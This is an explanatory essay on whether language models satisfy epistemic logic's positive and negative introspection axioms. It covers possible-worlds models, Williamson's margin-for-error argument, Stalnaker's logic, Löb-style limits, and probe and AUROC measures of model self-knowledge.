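# Do Language Models Satisfy the Introspection Axioms of Epistemic Logic?

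## What do the introspection axioms say?

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Its two introspection axioms concern what an agent knows about its own knowledge. Under axiom 4 (positive introspection), anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Under axiom 5 (negative introspection), anyone who does not know something knows that they do not know it. Philosophers still dispute both axioms.

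Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make errors that resemble failures of the introspection axioms. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Burkina Faso and it correctly answers Ouagadougou. This is a first-order answer, meaning one about the world. In a fresh conversation, the user asks whether the model knows the capital of Burkina Faso, which calls for a second-order judgment, meaning one about the model's own knowledge. If the reply is no, the error looks like a failure of axiom 4. If the model had named the wrong city and then replied yes, the error would look like a failure of axiom 5. The axioms have had an exact meaning since the 1960s, but how closely these errors match failures of the axioms depends on what "knows" means for a model, which needs its own definition.

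### Knowledge as ruling things out

Logicians write Kp for "the agent knows that p" and Bp for "the agent believes that p". With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", axiom 4 becomes Kp → KKp and axiom 5 becomes ¬Kp → K¬Kp. Logicians define when such formulas are true using possible worlds, each of which is one complete way things might be.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and may or may not contain a dog, so there are four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Suppose there is in fact a hen and no dog. Zoe hears clucking, so she can rule out the two worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell the actual world from the one with both animals.

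The accessibility relation records this. It links each world to the worlds that the agent, with the information it has there, cannot rule out. One can draw it as arrows: an arrow from w to v means that v is accessible from w. The rule for knowledge is then a single line:

Kp is true at world w if and only if p is true at every world accessible from w.

Zoe knows that there is a hen because there is one in both of the worlds open to her, but she does not know that there is a dog because there is one in only one of those worlds. Belief follows the same rule with its own relation.

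The same rule covers second-order knowledge, because it can be applied to its own results. Zoe hears clucking in both of the worlds open to her, so in both she knows about the hen, and therefore she knows that she knows. In both she also does not know about the dog, so she knows that she does not know. To check KKp, we follow the arrows for two steps instead of one and see whether p is true in every world we reach.

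### The axioms and the systems

Each introspection axiom requires a particular pattern of arrows. Zoe satisfies both axioms because her arrows fit both patterns.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | What the arrows must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | An agent that knows p, and knows that p implies q, knows q | No requirement |
| D | Bp → ¬B¬p | The agent never believes both p and its negation | Serial: at least one arrow leaves every world |
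| T | Kp → p | Whatever the agent knows is true | Reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself |
| 4 | Kp → KKp | The agent knows what it knows | Transitive: if arrows run from w to u and from u to v, one runs from w to v |
| 5 | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | The agent knows what it does not know | Euclidean: if arrows run from w to u and from w to v, one runs from u to v |

An axiom holds for every proposition, no matter which worlds the proposition is true in, if and only if the arrows have the property listed beside that axiom.

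Axiom 4 holds when the accessibility relation is transitive. If Kp is true at w, any world two steps from w is also one step from w, so p is true there, and KKp is true at w. Axiom 5 holds when the relation is Euclidean. If the agent does not know p at w, then p is false at some world u accessible from w. Every world accessible from w also has access to u, so the agent does not know p at any of those worlds, and at w it therefore knows that it does not know p.

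Axiom K holds automatically in this approach, which has drawbacks as well as advantages. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* that an agent that knows today's date and the rules of the calendar thereby counts as knowing what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. Logicians call this idealisation logical omniscience.

S4 consists of axioms K, T and 4. S5 adds axiom 5 and is the usual logic of ideal knowledge. Since people believe false things, the logic of belief replaces T with D, which requires only that beliefs be consistent. The resulting system, KD45, keeps both introspection axioms in their belief versions, Bp → BBp and ¬Bp → B¬Bp.

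Listing axiom 4 in S5 is redundant, because T and 5 already imply it. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) cites the economist Robert Aumann for this result. Suppose an agent satisfies T and 5. If it does not know p, then by 5 it knows that it does not know p. Conversely, if it knows that it does not know p, then by T it does not know p. So "it does not know p" and "it knows that it does not know p" are true in exactly the same worlds, and so are their negations, "it knows p" and "it does not know that it does not know p". Now suppose the agent knows p. Then it does not know that it does not know p, and by 5 it knows that it lacks this knowledge. It lacks this knowledge in exactly the worlds where it knows p, so it knows that it knows p.

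This means that if an agent's knowledge is always true and it always knows when it doesn't know something, it also always knows when it does. An agent whose knowledge is always true but that violates axiom 4 must therefore also violate axiom 5.

S5 also makes second-order questions redundant. KKp is equivalent to Kp, so asking an S5 agent whether it knows that it knows p gives the same answer as asking whether it knows p. Similarly, K¬Kp is equivalent to ¬Kp. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that for a single agent, every formula reduces to one with no K inside another.

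### Two small models in which introspection fails

Both of the models below are reflexive, so axiom T holds in them and the agent knows only truths.

In the three-world model, arrows run from w1 to w2 and from w2 to w3, but none runs from w1 to w3. The proposition p is true at w1 and w2 and false at w3.

| World | Accessible worlds | p | Kp | KKp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | w1, w2 | true | true | false |
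| w2 | w2, w3 | true | false | false |
| w3 | w3 | false | false | false |

At w1 the agent knows p, because it can rule out w3, the only world where p is false. But it cannot rule out w2, and at w2 it does not know p, because there it cannot rule out w3. The agent at w1 therefore does not know that it knows p, so Kp is true at w1 and KKp is false. Adding the missing arrow from w1 to w3 would make axiom 4 hold, but the agent would then no longer know p at w1.

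The same model necessarily breaks axiom 5. Let q be true at w2 and w3 and false at w1. The agent does not know q at w1, because q is false there. But at w1 it cannot rule out w2, where it would know q, so it does not know that it does not know q.

The two-world model isolates that second failure. It has an arrow from w1 to w2 but none back, and p is false at w1 and true at w2.

| World | Accessible worlds | p | ¬Kp | K¬Kp |
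|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | w1, w2 | false | true | false |
| w2 | w2 | true | false | false |

At w1 the agent does not know p, because p is false there. But it considers w2 possible, and at w2 it does know p. So at w1 it cannot rule out that it knows p, which makes ¬Kp true and K¬Kp false. The textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic* gives an everyday example in which misleading evidence leads someone to believe a falsehood and think they know it. They do not know it, because it is false, and they do not know that they do not know it. The wrong answer about Burkina Faso followed by a confident yes has the same structure.

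The arrows of the two-world model are transitive, so axiom 4 holds in it and only axiom 5 fails. Positive introspection therefore does not imply negative introspection. The logic in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) also validates axiom 4 but not axiom 5.

### Why computer scientists and economists chose S5

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright began the formal study of these principles in 1951. In his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, Jaakko Hintikka interpreted knowledge in terms of possible worlds. He accepted axiom 4 but rejected axiom 5. S5, which contains both axioms, gained much of its standing from later work outside philosophy.

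S5 appealed to computer scientists because it follows from a natural definition of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) studied networks of processors, each with only a local view of the system. They counted a processor as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every situation in which the processor would have the same view. "Having the same view" is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive, symmetric (an arrow one way means an arrow back) and transitive. Such a relation is also Euclidean, so all the S5 axioms follow.

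An example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrates negative introspection. Three variables x, y and z each have the value 0 or 1, and one processor can read x and y but not z. If the values are 0, 1 and 0, the processor cannot distinguish this state from 0, 1 and 1. It therefore knows that y is 1 but does not know the value of z. This is true in both states, so the processor also knows that it does not know the value of z.

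Economists arrived at the same logic through a model that Aumann published in 1976. It partitions the possible states of the world into cells, and an agent can distinguish between cells but not between states within a cell. The model assumes negative introspection. As Dov Samet observed, if agents are ignorant of their own ignorance, their information no longer forms a partition. Negative introspection suits models of perfectly rational players, who reason about their own information as fully as logic allows.

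Assuming axioms 4 and 5 also did little harm in multi-agent work. In *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?*, Ding, Holliday and Zhang (2019) remark that computer scientists and game theorists largely took the axioms for granted, because their problems concern what Ann believes about Bob's beliefs and seldom what Ann believes about her own. They also proved that, for belief, adding both axioms to the basic system K, or to K with D, yields no new theorems among formulas in which an operator for one agent never applies directly to another operator for the same agent. The result fails with axiom T. Questions about a language model's knowledge of itself involve a single agent's beliefs about its own beliefs, which this literature could mostly ignore.

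Whether a language model satisfies S5's introspection axioms depends on how knowledge is defined. Halpern and Moses stress that their definition ascribes knowledge to a processor whether or not the processor is "aware" of it or could compute it. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*, ascribes knowledge even to wires and does not require that an agent be able to answer questions based on what it knows. Under such a definition, a language model automatically satisfies axioms 4 and 5, even if it gets every question about its own knowledge wrong. The axioms become testable only when knowledge must be evident in the model's behavior or in something researchers can measure inside it.

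### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them in a large model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector by a fixed calculation that also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. The model then uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Developers adjust the weights until the model predicts text well, and then further so that it answers questions and follows instructions.

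This procedure doesn't include a list of things the model knows. The model answers "Do you know the capital of Burkina Faso?" and "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" by the same next-token calculation, and nothing in the design forces the two answers to agree. They agree only as far as training has made them agree, so experiments are needed to measure how far that is.

Some of those experiments use only the model's replies, while others use its hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer as it processes text. They are called hidden because they do not appear in the output, but anyone who has the weights can record them.

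Researchers read information from a model's hidden states by training a small classifier called a probe. They ask the model a few thousand questions, save the hidden state at a chosen layer for each one, and label it by whether the model's answer was correct. The probe is often a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, with weights chosen so that correct answers tend to score high and wrong ones low. The researchers then test it on questions not used in training. If it still separates correct answers from wrong ones, the hidden states carry information about whether the answer is right. This does not show that the model uses that information when it replies, because the probe is not part of the model.

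The usual measure of how well such scores work is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a model states its confidence that it can answer each of five questions. Its confidence is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on the three it then answers correctly, and 0.6 and 0.2 on the two it gets wrong. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

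AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave 0.99 to every question it could answer and 0.95 to every question it could not would have a perfect AUROC but still be very overconfident. AUROC also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes, because that depends on the choice of cut-off. If every score above 0.5 counts as "I can answer this", the model makes one omission and one illusion on the five questions. The omission is judging that it cannot answer a question it would answer correctly (scored 0.4), and the illusion is judging that it can answer a question it gets wrong (scored 0.6). Raising the cut-off to 0.65 removes only the illusion, while lowering it to 0.3 removes only the omission. The AUROC is 0.83 at all three cut-offs.

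## Should any reasoner be expected to satisfy them?

Philosophers have argued over positive introspection (axiom 4) since Hintikka defended it in 1962, but almost none accept negative introspection (axiom 5). San notes in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability* that even most defenders of axiom 4 reject axiom 5. If every fallible reasoner must break an axiom, a language model's failure to satisfy it shows only that the model is fallible.

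### The case for positive introspection

Hintikka's defence rests on a demanding concept of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs it from the premise that knowing p requires conclusive evidence for p, meaning evidence so strong that no further inquiry could give the agent a reason to stop believing p. If an agent's evidence left open the possibility that she does not know p, further inquiry could in principle reveal that she does not know it. That would give her a reason to stop believing p, because people should not believe what they do not know, so her evidence would not be conclusive. Conclusive evidence for p therefore always rules out the possibility that the agent does not know p, which allows her to know that she knows it.

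One can doubt the premise that people should not believe what they do not know. Someone who learns that her evidence for a friend's innocence falls short of knowledge may still reasonably believe the friend is innocent. Hintikka also claimed the result only for the strong concept, which let him set aside the objection that dogs and small children know things without having the concept of knowledge. By 1970 he treated the result as a problem for philosophers who use the strong concept, because its standard seems unrealistically high and evidence that met it would make further inquiry pointless.

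For more ordinary concepts of knowledge, the answer depends largely on what turns a true belief into knowledge. Internalists think the agent can check for this by introspection and reflection, so they tend to accept something like axiom 4. Externalists think the agent may be unable to check for it that way. On Alvin Goldman's reliabilist theory, for example, knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process. Someone whose belief comes from a reliable process she knows nothing about may have no way to find out that she knows.

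Daniel Greco has defended positive introspection differently, by appeal to coordination. In San's illustration, members of a task force at separate terminals must all enter the same code to disarm a bomb. If headquarters sends the code over an open channel, they all enter it. If headquarters sends it to each of them privately, everyone still knows the code, but each thinks that nobody else does, so they don't enter it. The open channel gives them common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the code, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Positive introspection would explain how people gain so many levels of knowledge so easily, because each level would lead to the next among people who know that they are all in the same position.

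San points out that the same explanation would work for ignorance. If headquarters retracts a code over the open channel, the team needs common knowledge that nobody knows the code, and the matching explanation relies on a form of negative introspection. Anyone who rejects this principle needs another account of the retraction case, which might well cover the original case too.

### Williamson's margin-for-error argument

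The most influential objection to axiom 4 comes from Timothy Williamson's book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). The short-sighted Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree and judges its height by eye. In San's version of the numbers, the tree is 100 inches tall. Magoo can tell that it is not 102 inches tall, but he cannot rule out 101. The argument has six premises:

- Perception: Magoo knows that the tree is not 102 inches tall.
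- Margin for error: if Magoo knows that the tree is not n inches tall, then it is not n − 1 inches tall either. If it were, n would be too close to the true height for him to rule out.
- Known margin: Magoo has thought about the limits of his eyesight, so he knows the margin-for-error premise.
- Closure: Magoo knows whatever follows logically from things he knows.
- Axiom 4: if Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it.
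- Axiom T: whatever Magoo knows is true.

Together they lead to a contradiction.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Magoo knows that the tree is not 102 inches tall | Perception |
| 2 | Magoo knows that he knows this | Axiom 4 |
| 3 | Magoo knows that the tree is not 101 inches tall | Step 2, known margin, closure |
| 4 | Magoo knows that he knows this | Axiom 4 |
| 5 | Magoo knows that the tree is not 100 inches tall | Step 4, known margin, closure |
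| 6 | The tree is not 100 inches tall | Axiom T |

But the tree is 100 inches tall. The argument uses axiom 4 at steps 2 and 4. Without it, Magoo still knows the conditional "if I know that the tree is not 102 inches tall, it is not 101 inches tall". But he cannot draw the conclusion, because he may not know that he knows that the tree is not 102 inches tall.

This is the three-world model of the previous section, with trees of 100, 101 and 102 inches as its worlds. Axiom 4 fails only at the edge of what Magoo can see. Two arrows from 100 reach no higher than 102, so he knows that he knows that the tree is not 103 inches tall. Each further level of knowledge requires the ruled-out height to be one inch greater, so he has 49 levels of knowledge that the tree is not 150 inches tall, but not a 50th.

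Williamson bases the margin premise on a safety condition, under which a true belief is knowledge only if the believer avoids false belief in sufficiently similar cases. Suppose the tree is 101 inches tall and Magoo correctly believes that it is not 102. A tree of 102 inches would look almost the same to him, so he could easily have held the same belief about that tree and been wrong. His true belief is therefore too lucky to count as knowledge.

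Williamson uses similar reasoning about inner states. Someone wakes up freezing at dawn and warms up very slowly, feeling hot by noon, and pays attention throughout to how cold she feels. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. By safety, if she knows at one millisecond that she feels cold, she must still feel cold at the next. So if she feels cold at any moment, she feels cold a millisecond later. It follows that she still feels cold at noon, which is false. Williamson concludes that people can feel cold without being able to know it, and he extends this conclusion to every condition that people gain or lose gradually. Knowing something seems to be one of these, so the argument also counts against axiom 4.

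### Replies to Williamson

Some critics reject the safety condition. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe someone who drinks a glass of pure water next to a lottery winner. She very nearly lost, and if she had, she would have poisoned the water with a toxin nobody could taste or see. The drinker could easily have been wrong, yet Neta and Rohrbaugh think he knows that the water is pure. If they are right, the margin premise loses its main support. But many people will have no firm intuition about whether he knows.

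Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré accept the margin but deny that it applies to everything Magoo knows. Égré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, distinguishes perceptual knowledge, which comes from Magoo's eyes, from reflective knowledge, which comes from thinking about what his eyes tell him. The one-inch margin applies to what he knows by sight. Magoo knows on reflection that if he can see that the tree is not n inches tall, it is not n − 1 inches tall. Dokic and Égré keep a mixed form of positive introspection, in which if Magoo sees that p, he knows on reflection that he sees that p.

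With these changes, the argument stops after one round. Magoo sees that the tree is not 102 inches tall, and he knows on reflection that he sees this. He infers that it is not 101 inches tall, which is true. To infer next that it is not 100 inches tall, he would have to see that it is not 101 inches tall, but he only inferred that.

Cohen (2023), in *The uncoordinated teachers puzzle*, reaches the same conclusion with a single concept of knowledge. In his example, Magoo looks at a clock showing 12:17 and can see only that the minute hand does not point to 00. A friend who studies perception tells him that his eyesight has a margin of one minute. Magoo can use this information once, to rule out 01. He cannot use it again to rule out 02, because his knowledge about 01 does not come from his eyesight alone, and the one-minute margin does not apply to knowledge from every source. For instance,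 if a reliable witness told him that the hand was not at 16, he would know it even though the hand was at 17.

Williamson could answer that all human knowledge is fallible and therefore has some margin for error. Cohen grants this for the sake of argument but denies that the same one-minute margin must apply each time. He leaves open that someone could derive a contradiction using a different margin at each stage of Magoo's reasoning.

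So the version with the tree needs more defence than it first seems. It does not follow that reflective knowledge is free of error. Égré supports the idea that it is with the example of judging by eye that a chair is less than two metres tall. He believes that he knows this, he knows that he believes it, and it seems to him that he could go on indefinitely. But these are facts about what he believes, and Axiom 4 requires Magoo to know that he *knows*, which also depends on whether his eyesight is accurate enough.

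Many philosophers give a milder response and accept only a weaker axiom, that whoever knows p is in a position to know that they know it. On one common definition, a person is in a position to know something if they would know it just by coming to believe it, with no change in their evidence or reliability. The weaker axiom allows for people who know something but have never asked themselves whether they know it. Williamson directs his argument at this version too, since Magoo has already thought as hard as he can about what he knows.

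In *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue against both versions without using margins. Their character Dudley knows that he has hands, but denies that he has 100 levels of this knowledge (knowing that he knows, and so on). He is sincere, so he believes his denial, and he never believes what he knows to be false. If axiom 4 held, he would have all 100 levels and know that he had them. He would then know that his denial was false, so he could not believe it. A defender of the axiom could reply that Dudley does not know that he has hands, but then anyone who disagreed with the axiom in this way would know nothing.

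Another of their cases counts against the weaker reading. Suppose that believing something requires a confidence of 0.7, and that Dudley wrongly thinks it requires 0.9. He is 0.7 confident that he has hands, so he believes it and, on their assumptions, knows it. But he thinks he does not believe it, and therefore that he does not know it. It is hard to see how he is in a position to know that he knows it. He is mistaken only about what knowing involves, which is one way for a reasoner to underrate its own knowledge.

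*Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan 2013) defends Williamson but shows that his margin premise needs more than safety. The person warming up might stop believing she feels cold at the exact moment she stops feeling cold. She would then never have a false belief about it, so a safety condition that forbids only nearby false beliefs might leave her knowledge intact right up to the boundary. Srinivasan therefore adds the empirical assumption that people who believe something in one situation are disposed to believe it in very similar ones. Someone who thinks that a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles, for example, is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. With dispositions like these, the person warming up could easily have gone on believing that she felt cold just after it stopped being true, which is enough to make her belief unsafe.

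The argument might not apply to creatures built differently from humans. Srinivasan describes Henrietta, who watches a glass drain and believes that it is at least half empty exactly when it is. Her confidence rises steeply and reaches 80 per cent, her threshold for belief, at the halfway point. Just before that, she is 79 per cent confident of something false. Srinivasan thinks this near-belief prevents her from knowing, at the halfway point, that the glass is at least half empty. If Henrietta's confidence instead jumped from 0 to 80 per cent at the halfway point, she could know that the glass was at least half empty whenever it was. Srinivasan considers it very implausible that humans work this way. Whether a language model's confidence changes smoothly or in jumps is an empirical question.

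The dispute remains open. *Knowing to infinity* describes one camp holding that if people know something, they know it at every level, and another holding that there is nothing they know at every level.

### What negative introspection costs

The main argument against axiom 5 assumes only that knowledge implies belief (Kp → Bp) and that beliefs are consistent (axiom D). Suppose an agent believes that it knows p when it does not.

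1. The agent does not know p, so by axiom 5 it knows that it does not know p.
2. Knowledge implies belief, so it believes that it does not know p.
3. It also believes that it does know p, so its beliefs contradict each other, and axiom D rules this out.

The supposition therefore cannot be true, so whenever the agent believes that it knows p, it does know p (BKp → Kp), and by axiom T, p is true.

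Wiśniewski (2025) calls the resulting formula, BKp → p, the "doxastic arrogance paradox". If it held, a mathematician could prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, just by believing they knew it. People are often sure they know things that are false, and language models seem to make the same mistake when they confidently give false answers.

The problem gets worse if we also assume that whoever believes p believes that they know p (Bp → BKp). This is plausible for firm belief, because someone who is certain of p will usually take themselves to know it. But then anyone who believes p also believes that they know p, which implies that they do know p. Belief and knowledge become the same thing, so the agent cannot have any false beliefs. Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that this collapse needs all four assumptions: axiom 5, axiom D, Kp →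 Bp and Bp → BKp.

The arrogance formula still follows if axiom 5 is limited to false propositions. Wiśniewski derives it from the principle that if p is false, the agent knows that it does not know p (¬p → K¬Kp). If p is false, the agent knows, and so believes, that it does not know p, and by axiom D it does not also believe that it knows p. So an agent that recognises its ignorance whenever p is false can never believe that it knows something false.

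San sets out another well-known objection, based on sceptical scenarios. Suppose that people in normal circumstances know that they are not brains in vats, and that everyone, even a brain in a vat, knows that normal people have this knowledge. A brain in a vat does not know that it is not one, because it is one. If it knew that it lacked this knowledge, it could conclude that it is not in normal circumstances and must be in a vat. But part of what is bad about its situation is that it cannot find this out. So it does not know that it lacks the knowledge. This case has the structure of the two-world model, with an arrow from the bad case to the normal one and none back.

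### Stalnaker's alternative

Something has to go, and Robert Stalnaker gives up axiom 5 for knowledge. In the system that Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, proposed, knowledge satisfies S4, and these five principles connect it to belief:

| Principle | Formula |
|---|---|
| Knowledge implies belief | Kp → Bp |
| Beliefs are consistent | Bp → ¬B¬p |
| The agent knows what it believes | Bp → KBp |
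| The agent knows what it does not believe | ¬Bp → K¬Bp |
| Whoever believes something believes that they know it | Bp → BKp |

As *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* explains the idea, an agent can be wrong about whether it knows p but not about whether it believes p, because knowledge depends on truth, which the agent can't access directly, while belief is a mental state it can access. The last principle is reasonable here because the belief in question is very strong, close to complete certainty.

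In this system, the agent believes p exactly when it does not know that it does not know p (Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp). To see why, suppose the agent believes p. Then it believes that it knows p, and since its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe that it does not know p. So it does not know that it does not know p. Now suppose the agent does not believe p. It knows that it does not believe p, and it knows that knowledge requires belief, so it knows that it does not know p.

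Axiom 5 fails for p when the agent does not know p and does not know that it does not know p. By the equivalence above, this happens exactly when the agent believes p without knowing it. Every false belief is therefore a failure of negative introspection. When the agent has no belief about p, it always knows that it does not know p.

The resulting logic of belief is KD45, which includes both introspection axioms. The logic of knowledge is S4.2, which lies between S4 and S5. Restoring axiom 5 for knowledge would again make belief equivalent to knowledge. Stalnaker accepts axiom 4 for knowledge only "provisionally", and *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* proves that dropping it from his system leaves the logic of belief unchanged.

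Introspection for belief still holds because two of the five principles assume it. If we instead drop axiom 4 and define belief as ¬K¬Kp, both introspection axioms can fail for belief, and the agent can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q". Stalnaker's solution therefore depends on the assumption that the agent has access to its own beliefs, which needs testing for a language model.

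### Could an agent at least come to know?

San proves that, given axiom T and the usual background logic, axioms 4 and 5 follow in full from two principles that seem weaker. The first is that if an agent knows p, it could know that it knows p (Kp → ◇KKp, where ◇ means "possibly"). The second is that if it does not know p, it could know that it does not (¬Kp → ◇K¬Kp). Someone who doubts both axioms might still accept these principles, since they require only that such knowledge be possible and so seem to allow for agents that often lack it.

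The result resembles the older Church–Fitch theorem. Suppose an agent could know any truth, and let p be a truth it does not know. Then "p is true and the agent does not know p" is also a truth, so the agent could know it. But then it would know p and also know that it does not know p, which is impossible. So if the agent could know any truth, it already knows every truth. San's proof applies the same reasoning to truths about what the agent knows.

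Anyone who accepts axiom 4 and rejects axiom 5 must therefore hold that some ignorance is impossible to recognise, even in principle. Those who reject axiom 4 can keep one of the weak principles, but not both. The positive one also faces an objection, because San extends Williamson's argument to it. The argument assumes that the observer knows his margin for error at many levels, about 100 in San's example. A defender of the weak principle can reply that nobody knows their own eyesight at that many levels.

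San draws a consequence for introspection, treated as a procedure that takes any proposition and reports whether the agent knows it. Suppose that the procedure always gives an answer and that the agent could always come to know what it reports. If the procedure were never wrong, both weak principles would hold, and so would axioms 4 and 5. So if an agent violates either axiom, the procedure must sometimes report knowledge that the agent lacks (an illusion) or miss knowledge that it has (an omission). Such an agent can avoid both errors only if the procedure sometimes gives no answer or if the agent can never come to know some of what it reports.

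### Limits from Gödel and Löb

Mathematical proof shows a similar asymmetry between the axioms. Kp can be read as "the theory proves p", for a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. Positive introspection then holds, because if the theory proves p, there is a finite proof, and the theory can carry out the calculation that checks it. So the theory also proves that it proves p.

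Negative introspection fails completely, because a consistent theory of this kind can never prove that it has no proof of a given sentence. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving even one sentence unprovable in the theory would amount to proving the theory consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A proof is finite and can be found and checked, but showing that none exists means ruling out infinitely many possible proofs.

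This limit matters for agents that count as knowing everything they could deduce, but it does not prevent a reasoner from recognising ordinary gaps in its information. For example, a program that stores a list of capital cities can easily report that it has no entry for Burkina Faso.

A related theorem, which Martin Löb proved in answer to a question from Leon Henkin, causes trouble for agents that can refer to their own sentences. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that such agents cannot satisfy S5. Let L be the sentence "If I know L, then 0 = 1". The argument also uses necessitation, the rule that an agent knows every theorem of its logic. It runs as follows:

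1. Suppose that the agent knows L. By axiom 4, it knows that it knows L. It also knows what L states, namely that if it knows L, then 0 = 1. By axiom K, it therefore knows that 0 = 1.
2. By axiom T, whatever it knows is true. So if the agent knows L, then 0 = 1.
3. That is just what L states, so the reasoning has proved L. By necessitation, the agent knows L.
4. Therefore 0 = 1.

Any other falsehood could replace "0 = 1", so the agent would know everything, true or false. This argument applies to S5 because axioms T and 5 imply axiom 4. It also applies to Hintikka's logic of knowledge, S4, which includes axiom 4.

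Dropping axiom 4 would not avoid the contradiction, however, because step 2 has a shorter proof that uses neither introspection axiom. Suppose that the agent knows L. By axiom T, L is true, so if the agent knows L, then 0 = 1. Under our supposition the agent does know L, so 0 = 1. Steps 3 and 4 then follow as before. For knowledge, the contradiction comes from axiom T, necessitation and self-reference, so it is only a weak argument against introspection in particular.

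Positive introspection (axiom 4) plays a larger part for belief. Axiom T is not available, and Ahrenbach's argument against KD45 requires axiom 4 to derive Löb's theorem, by which an agent that believes "if I believe p, then p" also believes p. By axiom D, the agent never believes that 0 = 1, so "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is trivially a theorem. By necessitation the agent believes this theorem, so by Löb's theorem it also believes that 0 = 1, which contradicts axiom D.

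Standard epistemic logic avoids all this because none of its formulas can refer to itself in this way. Ahrenbach replies that humans can think about sentences like L and that advanced artificial agents will be able to as well. He adds that logicians already allow self-reference when they define common knowledge as "p is true, and everyone knows this sentence". But S5 remains consistent with common knowledge added, so the example supports him less than it seems to. Knowing the sentence in that definition helps to make it true, whereas a falsehood would follow from knowing L.

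Another way to avoid the contradiction is to give up necessitation. An agent with limited time and memory does not know every theorem, so the contradiction need not arise for it. But without necessitation, the logic no longer describes an ideal reasoner.

### What a test can expect

Any reasoner that sometimes wrongly believes that it knows something will fail axiom 5, provided that its beliefs are consistent and its knowledge implies belief. Occasional failures by a language model would therefore be unsurprising, and a useful test would measure how often the model fails and on which questions. This argument accounts only for failures in which the reasoner mistakenly believes that it knows. A reasoner with no belief about the answer could still recognise that it does not know, as Stalnaker's agent always does. If a model claims to know an answer when it has none, the fact that everyone holds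 some false beliefs does not explain the claim.

Whether a reasoner can satisfy axiom 4 is still in dispute, so what a failure means depends partly on who is right about Magoo. Even if Williamson is right, his argument predicts failures only near the limit of what a reasoner can tell. Magoo may not know that he knows that the tree is not 102 inches tall, but he does know that he knows it is not 150 inches tall. By analogy, we might expect a model to be unsure whether it knows an answer that it only just gets right. Williamson's argument would not explain why a model denies knowing an answer that it gives correctly every time, however the question is worded. Perhaps such a model is making a mistake like Dudley's about what knowing requires.

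## What would count as a language model knowing that it knows?

The answer depends on what K stands for. For a language model it has at least four readings:

- Ascribed knowledge: p is true in every situation compatible with the model's weights and the text it has received.
- Probe-readable knowledge: p is true, and a probe can read from the hidden states that the model represents p as true.
- Stable correct answering: the model reliably gives the right answer, whatever the wording of the question.
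- Self-reported knowledge: the model says that it knows p.

Every model satisfies both introspection axioms under the ascribed reading. The other readings allow failures, and the most informative tests combine two of them.

### Knowledge that an analyst ascribes

Ascribed knowledge is the kind that Halpern and Moses attributed to processors. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) defined it the same way for any system of components, such as robots or sensors, but replaced a processor's view with a component's "local state". They meant it as a tool for system designers. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) describes the local state as holding all the information the agent can access. A poker player's state might include her cards, the bets so far and what she knows about the other players' habits. A language model's local state would be its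 weights and its context (the text it has received and produced so far).

Both axioms then hold by construction, because "having the same weights and context" is an equivalence relation. Even a model with random weights that produces only gibberish would satisfy both axioms, so no experiment could count against them.

What such a model knows about the world depends on which situations the analyst treats as possible. Suppose the analyst assumes that the training data always name the right capital and that a different capital would have led to different weights. The model then knows that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, even if it answers with the wrong city. If the analyst allows for errors in the training data, the same weights may be compatible with another capital, in which case the model does not know the capital, even if it always answers correctly.

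*Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern, Moses and Vardi, adds an algorithm to the agent's local state because agents often have to act on what they know. Given a statement, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent does not know the statement to be true, and "?" means that the algorithm cannot determine whether the agent knows it. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of every statement that gets a "Yes". Since a "Yes" can be wrong, algorithmic knowledge is a kind of belief. The algorithm is sound if every "Yes" and "No" matches the agent's ascribed knowledge, and complete if it never returns "?". When it is both, algorithmic and ascribed knowledge coincide.

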